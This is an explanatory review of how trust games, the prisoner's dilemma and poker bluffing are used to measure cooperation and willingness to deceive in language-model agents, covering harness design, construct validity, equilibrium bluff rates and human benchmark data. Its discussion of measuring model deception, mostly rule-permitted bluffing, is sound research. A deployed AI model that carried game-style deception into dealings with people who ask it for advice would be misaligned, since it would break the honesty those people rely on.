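# Trust Games and Poker Bluffing as Measures of Social Strategy in Language-Model Agents

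## The two games and the terms of measurement

Researchers use the trust game and poker to study how large language models treat other players. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. In the trust game, a player gives money to a stranger and may get some of it back. Researchers treat the amount given as a sign of cooperation. In poker, players bet on cards their opponents cannot see, so a player with a weak hand can bluff by betting as though it were strong. Researchers treat bluffing as a sign of willingness to deceive.

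Interest in both games is partly practical. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) note that people increasingly expect models to plan and act on incomplete information against opponents who adapt. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) compare handing a task to a model with the opening move of the trust game, because someone who asks a model for investment advice accepts a possible loss based on what they believe about the model.

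An easy way to find out how a model will act is to ask it. Psychologists call such answers self-report and usually collect them on a rating scale. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, personality questionnaires and tasks measuring risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, meaning strong enough that chance would rarely produce them. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A game instead makes the model choose an action with consequences for itself and someone else, though the money is almost always imaginary when a model plays.

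### How a language model plays a game

A model produces only text, so researchers write a program called a harness that turns the state of the game into text and the model's text back into a move. A model that repeatedly reads a situation, chooses an action and sees the result is a language-model agent. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical harness, from a platform on which models compete at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. At every decision, the model receives a written description of the current position and the game so far, and it must return one action in a fixed format. If the reply is illegal, the model gets another try. In poker, after a second illegal reply in a row, the harness makes the most conservative move available.

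Defaults like this can contaminate a measurement, since a fold supplied by the harness looks like a cautious choice by the model. The problem was small for Singla and colleagues, whose parsing failures stayed below 2% for all seven models. Their program looked for a correctly structured reply, then searched the free text for an action, and checked or folded on the model's behalf only if both failed. The problem was larger with older and smaller models. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked models to give away part of $10. Most stayed within that limit, but the smallest Llama model often did not.

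The model does not change between rounds, so its only information about earlier play is what the harness supplies, which varies widely across the studies. In the repeated trust game of Xie and colleagues, the prompt for each new round includes the sums from the previous round. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues supply the complete text of every earlier hand in a 100-hand episode. Singla and colleagues let each model keep a notebook of up to 16,000 characters, which it could rewrite after every hand. They also replaced opponents' names with labels such as "Player 1" and "Player 2" so that no model could adjust its play to a brand's reputation.

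The prompt also sets a goal. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instructed their poker players to maximise expected winnings and to start from game-theoretically optimal play, because a model without that instruction might reasonably protect its chips or try to be entertaining. The instruction is sensible for measuring skill but makes a disposition to deceive harder to measure, because optimal poker includes bluffing and a model that bluffs is partly following instructions. Xie and colleagues introduced a different complication by using persona prompts, which tell the model to act as a person with stated traits. Each of their 53 personas had a name, age, job and background, so the sums they recorded reflect the choices of a model playing a character.

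### The trust game

The trust game has two players, a sender and a receiver. Suppose the sender starts with $10 and the receiver with nothing. The sender transfers $5, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver holds $15. The receiver returns $7 and keeps $8. The sender ends with $12, the $5 held back plus the $7 returned.

A sender who transfers $x$ and gets back $y$ ends with $10 - x + y$, and the receiver ends with $3x - y$. Their combined total is $10 + 2x$, which depends only on the transfer. The return affects only how that total is split.

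Researchers take two measurements from this. The amount sent, $x$, stands for trust. The share returned stands for trustworthiness, and Yan and colleagues define it as a return ratio:

$$r = \frac{y}{3x}$$

In the example $r$ is 7/15, or about 47%. The sender breaks even when $r$ is one third, so a receiver who returns 30% of the tripled sum leaves the sender with a loss. The ratio is undefined when the sender transfers nothing, which is one reason to fix the transfers in advance. Yan and colleagues fixed them at $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9 when they asked models to predict what a receiver would return. They were more interested in trustworthiness than in trust because they saw a person who delegates work to a model as the sender and the model as the receiver.

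Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced the game as an investment experiment in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. To rule out reputation built over repeated play, binding contracts and the threat of punishment as reasons for handing money to a stranger, they made the game one-shot (each pair played once) and anonymous, under a double-blind procedure. Purely selfish players would transfer nothing, yet 30 of the 32 senders sent something, according to EconPort's teaching summary of the experiment.

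Both players in the 1995 game began with $10, so the moves in the example above would have left them with $12 and $18. A sender may give money to a receiver who starts with nothing simply to even things out, without expecting any back, but that motive disappears when both start with $10. Yan and colleagues state in their prompt that both players receive money at the start. Xie and colleagues mention only the sender's $10 in theirs and leave the receiver's starting sum unspecified, so sums from the two set-ups are not strictly comparable.

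In the repeated game, the same two players meet for several rounds, with a fresh $10 each time. The sender may transfer money in round two to reward what the receiver did in round one, and the receiver may return a generous amount to attract more money in round three. A selfish player who plans ahead can therefore look trustworthy for a while. The repeated game shows how an agent reacts to the way it is treated, while the one-shot game comes closer to showing how it treats a stranger.

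### The prisoner's dilemma

Many studies measure cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma instead. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing the other's choice. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), each gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect; a lone defector gets $T$ and a lone cooperator gets $S$. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

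$$T > R > P > S$$

In an example game, if the other player cooperates, defecting pays $5 and cooperating pays $3. If the other player defects, defecting pays $1 and cooperating pays nothing. Defecting therefore pays more whatever the other player does, but if both players defect, they get $1 each instead of the $3 each they would have got by cooperating.

The players in this game are in identical positions and move at the same time, so a single choice reflects both trust and trustworthiness. A player may defect out of greed for the $5 or fear of ending up with nothing, and the move looks the same either way. The trust game separates these motives better because the sender takes a risk, while the receiver in a one-shot game already holds the money and has nothing to fear. The trust game also records a sum on a scale, while the dilemma records only one of two moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia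 of Philosophy treats trust games as versions of the dilemma in which the players move one after the other. The dilemma can also be repeated, with the same complications about reputation as in the repeated trust game.

Poker differs more from the other two games because one player's winnings are the other players' losses, so players have no joint gain to protect and no move counts as cooperating with an opponent. Poker also requires hidden information, which the other games do not, and this makes bluffing possible.

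### Poker

Studies in this field mostly use no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards. After a first round of betting, the dealer turns up three shared cards (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each step. All bets go into the pot, which starts with small forced bets called the blinds.

A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand and any money already in the pot), call (match the bet), or raise (increase it). If there is no bet to match, a player can check (pass) or bet. "No-limit" means a player can bet everything they have. If more than one player remains after the last round, the pot goes to the player with the best five-card hand made from their two private cards and the five shared ones. If everyone else folds, the remaining player wins the pot without showing any cards.

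Equity is the share of the pot that a hand would win on average if the dealer dealt the remaining cards with no further betting. Suppose one player holds the eight and seven of hearts and the other holds two nines, neither of them a heart. The flop is the king and five of hearts and the two of clubs, and the turn is the jack of spades. The first player has four hearts and needs a fifth for a flush, which would beat the nines. Nine of the 44 unseen cards are hearts, so this player's equity is 9/44, about 20%. The river is the three of diamonds, which doesn't complete the flush, so the equity falls to zero. The first player then bets $30 into a $40 pot, as someone holding a king might, and the opponent folds the better hand. The bet is a bluff because it represents a stronger hand than the player holds.

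Real hands are harder to classify. Singla and colleagues present one as a bluff by Grok 4, which held an ace and an eight while the shared cards were a two, a ten, a three and another two. Grok 4 wrote that it had missed the flop completely. It bet twice, and DeepSeek V3.1 folded a king and a jack. But Grok 4 was ahead, because neither player had improved and an ace beats a king. Only six of the 44 unseen cards would have put DeepSeek V3.1 ahead, so Grok 4's equity against that hand was about 86%. The play counts as a bluff if judged by Grok 4's written reasoning, but not if judged by the cards.

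A bluff rate is the number of bluffs divided by the number of opportunities to bluff, so it depends as much on how opportunities are counted as on how bluffs are counted. Singla and colleagues counted a bet, raise or all-in after the flop as a bluff attempt if the player's equity was below 35%, and divided the number of attempts by the total number of bets, raises and all-ins after the flop. Grok 4's six attempts gave a rate of 5.5%, but would give 0.6% if divided by the tournament's 1,000 hands.

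It also matters whether opponents discover a bluff. In ordinary poker, a player whose bluff succeeds doesn't have to show their cards. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reveal both players' private cards after every hand to help models learn about each other, so a bluff makes the bluffer somewhat less credible for the rest of the episode.

### Constructs, proxies and correlations

Trust and willingness to deceive are constructs. A construct, in the sense used in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), is a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. A behavioural proxy is an observable action that stands in for a construct, as the $5 transfer does for the sender's trust. A self-report of trust would be the sender's rating, from one to five, of the sentence "Most people can be trusted".

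Reliability is the extent to which a measure gives the same ranking when repeated. If seven models play 1,000 hands twice and the model that bluffs the most in the first run bluffs the least in the second, the bluff rate is unreliable. Some instability is expected because models usually pick their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt with $5 once and $8 the next time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links reliability to random errors of this kind and validity to systematic ones. Playing more rounds averages out random error but doesn't correct systematic error, such as a low bluff rate caused by a model misreading its cards.

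That second problem concerns construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is supposed to. Two checks are common, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) traces both to Campbell and Fiske (1959). Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct. If the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma both measure cooperativeness, models that send more in the first should also cooperate more in the second. Discriminant validity is low agreement between measures of different constructs. Ranking models by bluff rate, for example, should not simply reproduce their ranking by mathematical ability.

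Measures can fail either check. Desai and colleagues compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks nominally on the same subject often agreed only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a subject. Two games run through the same harness could likewise agree for reasons unrelated to social strategy, such as both favouring models that follow formatting instructions.

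Researchers usually express agreement as a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to +1. At +1 two measures rise together perfectly, at −1 one falls as the other rises, and at 0 there is no consistent trend. Pearson's coefficient works on the values themselves:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ might be the average transfer of model $i$ and $y_i$ its bluff rate, with $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ the averages over all the models. This $r$ is not the return ratio above. A high correlation can be less informative than it seems. Yan and colleagues predicted GPT-4.1's returns in the trust game from an estimate of the model's prior expectations, and the predictions correlated with the actual returns at 0.82. Predictions that instead assumed every return ratio was equally likely beforehand had a correlation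 of 0.79.

Spearman's coefficient replaces the values with ranks, so one extreme model cannot dominate the result. With no ties, and with $d_i$ as the difference between model $i$'s two ranks in a panel of $n$ models, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Singla and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare their seven models' ranks by chips won with their ranks by average score on nine aspects of play. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on chips and fifth on average score. Qwen3-max's two ranks differed by three places, three other models' ranks differed by one, and the remaining two models had the same rank on both lists. The squared differences add up to 28, which gives $\rho = 1 - 168/336 = 0.50$. The paper reports 0.571, which does not match its printed ranks. Either value indicates moderate agreement, which chance could easily produce with only seven models.

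## What a transfer and a bluff can reveal in theory

### Selfish play in the trust game

Game theorists solve the trust game from the last move backwards, a method called backward induction. Suppose both players care only about their own money, and each knows this about the other. The receiver moves last and loses a dollar for every dollar returned, so the receiver returns nothing. The sender foresees this. A transfer of $x$ would leave the sender with $10 - x$, so the sender transfers nothing. These two strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If both players start with $10, they finish with $20 in total, half the $40 they would have had after a full transfer.

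People don't play like this. *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) reports that in the 1995 experiment senders transferred $5.16 on average and receivers returned $4.66, so the average sender lost 50 cents. When the experimenters showed these results to a new group before play, the averages were $5.36 and $6.46. Cox points out that such results are evidence against the assumption of selfishness, not against game theory. Backward induction still works if the receiver likes to be fair, but it gives a different answer. If the sender expects this receiver to return half of the tripled sum, even a selfish sender does best by transferring all $10. A positive transfer in a one-shot game therefore rules out little beyond a selfish sender who expects a selfish receiver.

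### Repetition

Repetition makes even that combination possible. Suppose two selfish players have a probability $\delta$ of playing another round after each one. The sender transfers $x$ every round as long as the receiver has always returned a share $r$ of the tripled sum, and after one failure never transfers anything again. A receiver who keeps everything gets $3x$ once. A receiver who goes along with the arrangement gets $(1-r)3x$ per round, for an average of $1/(1-\delta)$ rounds counting the current one. Going along pays at least as well when

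$$\frac{(1-r)\,3x}{1-\delta} \ge 3x, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad \delta \ge r$$

If the sender expects half of the tripled transfer back, a selfish receiver will keep returning that much as long as the chance of another round is at least 50%. The sender gains too, since any return above one third is a profit. The threat to stop sending is credible because, once neither player expects cooperation, the sender does best by sending nothing and the receiver by returning nothing.

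This arrangement fails when both players know which round is last. In that round the receiver has nothing to lose and keeps everything, so the sender transfers nothing. Cooperating in the round before then can't affect later play either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. It also predicts constant defection in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects an earlier version of its own analysis, which had compared models' play over 15 rounds of the dilemma with that prediction. The prompt gave only the current round number and never mentioned when play would stop, so players who thought the game likely to continue could have been in equilibrium while cooperating.

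A transfer in a repeated game may come from altruism, a belief that the partner will reciprocate, a willingness to take risks, or calculation about later rounds. Making the game one-shot and anonymous removes only the last motive. Researchers separate the other three with control games, which change one feature of the trust game and keep the rest.

### Control games

In the dictator game, the sender can still give away up to $10 and the experimenter still triples it, but the receiver cannot return anything. A sender who gives money anyway must be altruistic or dislike unequal outcomes. Cox had 32 pairs play the trust game and 30 other pairs play the dictator game. Senders gave an average of $6.0 in the trust game and $3.6 in the dictator game, according to the figures that Xie and colleagues quote. Cox attributes the $2.4 difference to trust. That is 40% of the $6.0 that a researcher using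 only the trust game would have counted as trust.

In a 2024 paper, Xie and colleagues made the same comparison with GPT-4 playing personas. GPT-4 sent $6.9 in the trust game and $6.3 in the dictator game, so only $0.6 of its trust-game transfer, about 9%, depended on the chance of getting something back. On the usual measure, GPT-4 was a little more trusting than people. After subtracting the dictator-game transfer, it looks much less trusting and much more generous than people.

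Cox also ran a control for receivers, in which another 32 pairs started with the sums that trust-game players held after the transfer, but no sender had chosen to transfer anything. The player in the receiver's position could still give money, but not to repay a kindness. These players gave less than real receivers did, so Cox concluded that some of the money returned in the trust game is repayment. A replication by Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, casts doubt on that conclusion. It repeated the design online with participants in the United States and found the same result for senders, but receivers in the trust game did not return significantly more than players who had received the money automatically. A high return ratio may mostly reflect a general preference for fairness.

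The subtraction also depends on an assumption that may be wrong. Ashraf and colleagues (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that Cox and an earlier study used different people in each game and assumed that the motives add up. But a sender might feel generous only towards someone who has a chance to behave well. The dictator game would then remove that generosity along with the trust, and the subtraction would count both as trust.

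Separating trust from an appetite for risk takes a lottery with matched odds. In one design that Xie and colleagues borrowed from research on people, a player can take a safe option that pays both players $10, or rely on the other player. If the other player cooperates, both get $15. If not, the first player gets $8 and the other gets $22. The first player states the lowest probability of cooperation, $p$, at which they would take the chance. Someone who cares only about their own average winnings should accept when

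$$15p + 8(1-p) \ge 10, \quad \text{or} \quad p \ge \tfrac{2}{7} \approx 29\%$$

The control, called the risky dictator game, keeps every payoff the same but replaces the other player's decision with a random draw. Someone who demands a 50% chance of the good outcome before accepting the draw dislikes either risk or seeing the other player get $22. If the same person demands 70% when a human being decides, the extra 20 percentage points reflect something about relying on people, such as a dislike of betrayal. A simple choice between a gamble and a fixed sum removes the other player entirely.

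### How often to bluff

*When to Hold Em* (2021) sets psychology aside by considering a game against a computer programmed to play perfectly. Bluffing is still profitable against this opponent, even though it can't be rattled into a mistake, and in simple cases the right amount of bluffing is easy to calculate.

Suppose the last card is out, the pot is $P$, and one player can bet $B$ or check. This player, the bettor, has either a hand that is sure to win or a hand that is sure to lose. The opponent has a middling hand that beats only a bluff. Let $q$ be the share of the bettor's bets that are bluffs. An opponent who calls wins $P + B$ against a bluff and loses $B$ against a strong hand, while folding wins and loses nothing more. Calling and folding are equally good when

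$$q(P+B) - (1-q)B = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{B}{P+2B}$$

If the bettor bluffs less than this, the opponent can fold to every bet, and the bettor's strong hands never win more than the pot. If the bettor bluffs more, the opponent can profit by calling every time. Zolotow (2019), in *Thoughts on Game Theory*, a column for poker players, gives the same formula. Under this formula, a half-pot bet should be a bluff 25% of the time, and a pot-sized bet 33% of the time.

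The opponent can make a similar calculation about how often to call. A bluff wins $P$ when the opponent folds and loses $B$ when the opponent calls, so it breaks even if the opponent calls with frequency $P/(P+B)$. Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, call this the minimum defense frequency. Against an opponent who calls this often, a bluff earns no more on average than giving up the hand. The benefit of bluffing comes when the bettor has a strong hand, because an opponent who knows that some bets are bluffs has to call sometimes.

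In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson call betting only strong hands the "honest" strategy, and their formulas show how much money a bettor gives up by using it. Suppose each player puts $1 in the pot, the bet is $2, and the bettor is strong half the time. An opponent who knows the bettor is honest folds to every bet, and the bettor breaks even. A bettor who also bluffs with half of the weak hands makes an average of 50 cents a hand, whether the opponent calls or folds.

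This bettor bluffs with half of the weak hands, which is a quarter of all hands and a third of all bets. A paper could report any of these as "the bluff rate", but only the share of bets follows from the bet size alone. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the example of a pot-sized bet by a player who is strong only a quarter of the time. That player should bluff with one in six weak hands instead of half of them, but bluffs still make up a third of the bets.

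The prompt in *PokerSkill* (2026), a system for getting language models to play poker well, sets the proportion of bluffs at $B/(P+B)$. This is the correct number of bluffs per strong bet, but it is easy to mistake for the share of all bets that should be bluffs. If a model made that mistake, half of its pot-sized bets would be bluffs, and an opponent could make money by always calling.

| Size of bet | Bluffs as a share of all bets | Bluffs per strong bet | How often the opponent should call |
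|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the pot | 17% | 0.20 | 80% |
| Half the pot | 25% | 0.33 | 67% |
| The pot | 33% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Twice the pot | 40% | 0.67 | 33% |

The formula can fail when its assumptions don't hold. Ferguson and Ferguson show that if the bettor in a pot-sized bet is strong more than two thirds of the time, the bettor should bet every hand and the opponent should always fold. In real poker, opponents sometimes hold very strong hands, and weak hands can still improve until the last card is dealt. Ganzfried and Chiswick solved 100,000 small games with random card distributions. For a pot-sized bet, the single calling frequency that best fit the solutions was 46.6%, fairly close to the formula's 50%, but the right frequency was well below that when the bettor tended to have the better cards.

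The largest departures come from imperfect opponents. Zolotow notes that if an opponent folds to quarter-pot bets 40% of the time, betting any hand makes an immediate profit. A skilled player would bluff such an opponent far more than 17% of the time, and would never bluff someone who never folds.

### Kuhn poker

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) introduced a game small enough to solve completely. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put $1 in the pot and receive one card. The first player can check or bet $1. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can check or bet $1, and if the second player bets, the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

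A player should never call a bet with the jack or fold the king. Betting with the queen achieves little, because a jack will fold and a king will call. The interesting choice is whether to bet with the jack, which is always a bluff.

Kuhn found that the second player has only one equilibrium strategy:

- After a check, bet with the king every time, with the jack one third of the time, and never with the queen.
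- After a bet, call with the king every time and with the queen one third of the time.

The first player has a range of equilibrium strategies. They can open by betting the jack with any probability $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3, as long as they bet the king with probability $3\alpha$. They never open by betting the queen, but if they check it and then face a bet, they call with probability $\alpha + 1/3$. Since they bet three kings for every jack, a quarter of their opening bets are bluffs, which matches the formula for a bet of half the pot. $\alpha$ can't exceed 1/3 because at 1/3 they already bet every king.

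To see why the first player has this freedom, suppose they hold the jack. Checking loses their $1 for certain. A bluff succeeds only if the second player has the queen and folds it, which happens with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}$. The average result of bluffing is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(+1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-2) = -1$$

This is the same as checking. Every strategy in the range loses an average of 1/18 of a dollar per hand against a perfect opponent, which is the best the first player can do. So a first player who never bluffs may be playing perfectly, but a second player who never bluffs is making a mistake, because the first player can respond by folding the queen to every bet.

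*AlphaExploitem* (2026) tests a poker-playing program against the equilibrium with $\alpha = 1/3$, which is a reasonable reference opponent. But a researcher who used that equilibrium as the standard for bluffing would score a first player who never bets the jack as far too reluctant to bluff, even though that player may have made no error.

A first player with $\alpha = 0$ also checks every king, hoping that the second player will bet into it. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) classes this kind of trap as deceptive behaviour along with bluffing, but a bluff rate does not count it.

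Kuhn also solved the game for other stakes. If the bet is $2 instead of $1, the first player never bluffs, and the second player can safely bet only with the king. A player with the jack faces a king half the time, so even if the queen always folds, a $2 bluff is equally likely to win $1 or lose $3. The average is again a loss of $1, and the loss grows if the queen ever calls. Under the general formula, a third of these pot-sized bets would be bluffs, but the formula assumes that the opponent never holds a very strong hand.

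With a larger deck, it becomes clearer which weak hands to bluff. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* solves the game for hands spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first player bets the weakest ninth and the strongest third of hands and checks the rest, so a quarter of the bets are again bluffs. *Limit Continuous Poker* (Spears, 2026) describes the same pattern in a related game that John von Neumann devised. A study that counted every below-average hand as an opportunity to bluff would include many hands that a perfect player always checks.

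### Reading a bluff rate

A skilled poker player who wants to win will bluff, even with no wish to deceive anyone. One who never bluffs may be honest, timid or unskilled. Theory gives little help in telling honesty from timidity, because at equilibrium both discourage bluffing. In Kuhn poker, the first player with the jack can check and lose $1 for certain, or bluff and lose the same amount on average with more risk. A slight dislike of either risk or misleading people is enough to make checking the better choice.

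The rest of a player's game may help explain why it rarely bluffs. A timid player should also call too rarely, while an unskilled one should make many kinds of mistakes, such as betting middling hands for no reason. If a player bets strong hands well, calls about as often as it should and still checks nearly every weak hand, reluctance to deceive becomes a more plausible explanation. Skill cannot explain frequent bluffs against an opponent who never folds, but these bluffs are not good evidence of a taste for deception either, because a player that misread its cards or forgot how the opponent behaves would also make them.

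A raw bluffing rate means little unless it is compared with the equilibrium rate for the same game, seat and bet size. Pechon-Elkins and Chun study bluffing with a game called Strategic Claim. In the equilibrium they computed, players bluff on two thirds of their low values, which is twice the rate at which the second player in Kuhn poker should bet the jack.

Small samples also add noise. If a player's true bluffing rate is one third of bets, the observed rate over 30 bets will usually fall between about 16% and 50%. Over 300 bets, the range narrows to between 28% and 39%. A study with 30 bets per model could not distinguish a model that follows the formula for pot-sized bets from one that bluffs half as often or 1.5 times as often.

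### Whether bluffing is deception

It's not obvious that a bluff in poker deceives anyone, because the rules allow bluffing and every player expects it. Poker researchers still often write as though bluffing is dishonest. Ferguson and Ferguson, for example, imply this by calling a strategy "honest".

On the traditional definition, a person lies by asserting something they believe to be false, intending someone else to believe it. A silent bluff is not a lie because, under the rules, a bet only puts money in the pot and asserts nothing about the cards. Some philosophers drop the intention to mislead and instead require that the speaker vouch for the truth of the statement. On that view, even a player who falsely says "I have the flush" may not be lying, since no one at a poker table vouches for such remarks. Strategic Claim comes closer to lying than poker does because its players state a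 number, although its rules allow false claims and let opponents challenge them.

Deception is broader and usually means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, in any way. People who leave a light on so that burglars will think someone is home are trying to deceive without asserting anything.

The best argument that bluffing is deception is that a bluff makes an opponent fold the better hand only if the opponent thinks the bluffer is likely enough to have a strong one. Good players choose their bluffs with this in mind, and the *PokerSkill* prompt instructs models to bluff only when their earlier bets are consistent with a strong hand. On this argument, bluffing is still deception when the rules permit it, although permission affects whether it is wrong. Feints in fencing are also legal, and every fencer expects them, but their purpose is still to fool the other fencer.

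The best argument that bluffing is not deception is that, at equilibrium, the opponent has no false beliefs. A well-informed opponent facing a pot-sized bet correctly believes there is a one-third chance that it is a bluff. The bettor could announce the strategy before the game and lose nothing, as long as the cards stayed hidden. Few deceptions would still work after such an announcement. On this view, bluffing conceals information, much as keeping one's cards face down does.

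The disagreement is over whether deception requires an outright false belief. When the bettor is strong half the time and bluffs at the correct rate with pot-sized bets, a bet raises the opponent's estimate of a strong hand from 50% to 67%. That estimate is accurate over many hands, but in each hand where the bettor is bluffing, the bet has deliberately made the opponent more confident of something false. If deliberately raising someone's confidence in a falsehood is enough for deception, bluffing qualifies. This definition seems closer to how people normally use the word, since a con artist who leaves a victim only fairly sure has still deceived them.

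Players also bluff more than the equilibrium rate against opponents who fold too often. If an opponent does so because they wrongly believe the player rarely bluffs, the player is exploiting a false belief, and the bluff can count as deception even on the stricter definition. But an opponent may also fold too often out of caution, without any false belief.

Both definitions refer to intentions, and it is disputed whether language models have any. Pechon-Elkins and Chun avoid a similar problem with theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, by defining it through behaviour alone. The same approach would count a model as deceptive if it acts as though it were trying to raise an opponent's confidence in something false. But poker players have agreed to a game that allows this, unlike people who ask a model for advice.

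## How well games match questionnaires in people

A transfer or a bluff can have several motives, so researchers have had the same people play games and answer questionnaires to see whether the results agree. When they agree at all, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. This is a rough guide to what to expect from the same comparison across language models.

### What people send and return

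*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 repetitions of the 1995 experiment, which together had more than 23,000 participants. On average, senders transferred 50% of their money and receivers returned 37%, according to the summary in *The effects of exposure to images of others' suffering and vulnerability*. If the experimenter triples a $5 transfer to $15, a 37% return gives the sender about $5.55.

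Average transfers and returns in trust games depend on procedure. Johnson and Mislin found that transfers varied with whether payment was random and whether the partner was simulated. Returns varied with the size of the multiplier, whether people played both roles and whether they were students. There is therefore no single human average to compare with a model that plays a scripted partner for imaginary money.

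Averages also don't show how much people differ. In *The determinants of trust*, which used representative samples from six countries, senders gave an average of 6 units out of 10, but 40% gave exactly half, 28% gave everything and 5% gave nothing. An agent that sent 5 units every time would be close to the human average but show none of this variation.

### Trust questions and the trust game

In *Measuring Trust*, Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates. Three to four weeks later, 196 of them played a trust game in which the sender had $15 and the experimenters doubled the transfer instead of tripling it. The players met beforehand, and some already knew each other. Senders transferred $12.41 on average, and 68 of the 96 sent everything. Receivers returned an average of 45.5% of the doubled amount, slightly less than the half that a sender needs to break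 even.

Social scientists often compare levels of trust by asking whether most people can be trusted or caution is wiser. Students who gave the trusting answer to this question on the survey sent only 22 cents more than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten of the survey's twelve measures of trusting attitudes, including two long psychological scales, had no significant relation to the amount sent. But the estimates were imprecise. With 93 senders in the analysis, a true difference between the trusting students and the others of anywhere from about −$1.80 to +$2.20 would fit the data, so a modest link is still possible.

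The two questions that did predict transfers were both about strangers. Students who disagreed that "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more than those who agreed. Glaeser and colleagues acknowledge that two significant results among so many questions could be luck, but they had some reason to think otherwise. The questions predicted transfers between strangers but not between friends. They also predicted behaviour in a second task, in which students put a price on having an experimenter drop an envelope containing $10 and addressed to the student in a public place. A student who trusts passers-by to return the envelope should value the drop more.

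Questions about past actions correlated somewhat more strongly with behaviour than most questions about attitudes did. An index of how often students lent money, lent possessions and left their door unlocked correlated 0.22 with the amount sent (93 senders) and 0.15 with the envelope valuations (183 students). The two behavioural measures, transfers and envelope valuations, correlated at only 0.16 among 95 senders.

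Trust questions were better at predicting what receivers did. An index of three questions about whether other people are trustworthy, fair and helpful correlated 0.34 with the share returned by 88 receivers. Receivers' ratings of their own trustworthiness did not predict the share they returned. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that people judge others by themselves, so trustworthy people tend to think others are trustworthy too. They conclude that the best way to find out whether someone is trustworthy is to ask whether they trust others.

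### Personality across many games

Much larger samples are now available. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of 51 personality traits and six games, including the trust game, the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. Two of the traits, honesty-humility and agreeableness, are especially relevant to cooperation. Honesty-humility, one of six broad traits in the HEXACO model of personality, is a tendency to be sincere and fair even when one could get away with exploiting someone. Agreeableness appears both in HEXACO, where it is mostly about patience and forgiveness, and in the older Big Five model, where it also covers warmth and sympathy.

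The table gives correlations with generous or cooperative behaviour. Thielmann and colleagues adjusted these correlations for unreliable measurement. The brackets give the number of people in the first column of results and the number of separate samples in the other two.

| Trait | All six games (people) | Trust game, sender (samples) | Trust game, receiver (samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.20 (16,903) | 0.11 (12) | 0.22 (7) |
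| Agreeableness, Big Five | 0.12 (24,282) | 0.09 (28) | 0.13 (28) |
| Agreeableness, HEXACO | 0.10 (13,674) | 0.09 (12) | 0.11 (7) |
| Tendency to trust | 0.14 (35,445) | 0.16 (44) | 0.11 (27) |
| Machiavellianism | −0.16 (6,858) | −0.16 (10) | −0.20 (11) |
| Social value orientation | 0.26 (42,779) | 0.27 (15) | 0.40 (6) |

These correlations are small: at 0.20, honesty-humility accounts for about 4% of the variation in behaviour. Of all 51 traits, social value orientation, the weight a person gives to other people's gains, had the strongest correlation with behaviour. But researchers typically measure it by having people divide hypothetical sums, so correlating it with behaviour in a game is close to comparing one game with another.

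The correlations do follow a sensible pattern. Honesty-humility was most closely related to behaviour when a player could exploit someone without risk, with correlations of 0.26 in the dictator game and 0.22 for receivers in the trust game. The correlation was 0.11 for senders, who risk being exploited themselves, and 0.02 for people who could only accept or reject another player's offer. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce this ordering, so both the questionnaire and the games seem to measure something real.

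The larger samples also cast doubt on the conclusion that trust questions measure trustworthiness instead of trust. In those samples, a general tendency to trust correlated slightly more with sending than with returning, the opposite of the Harvard result. The Harvard study had only 93 senders, which gave it about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.16. An 80% chance would require about 300 people.

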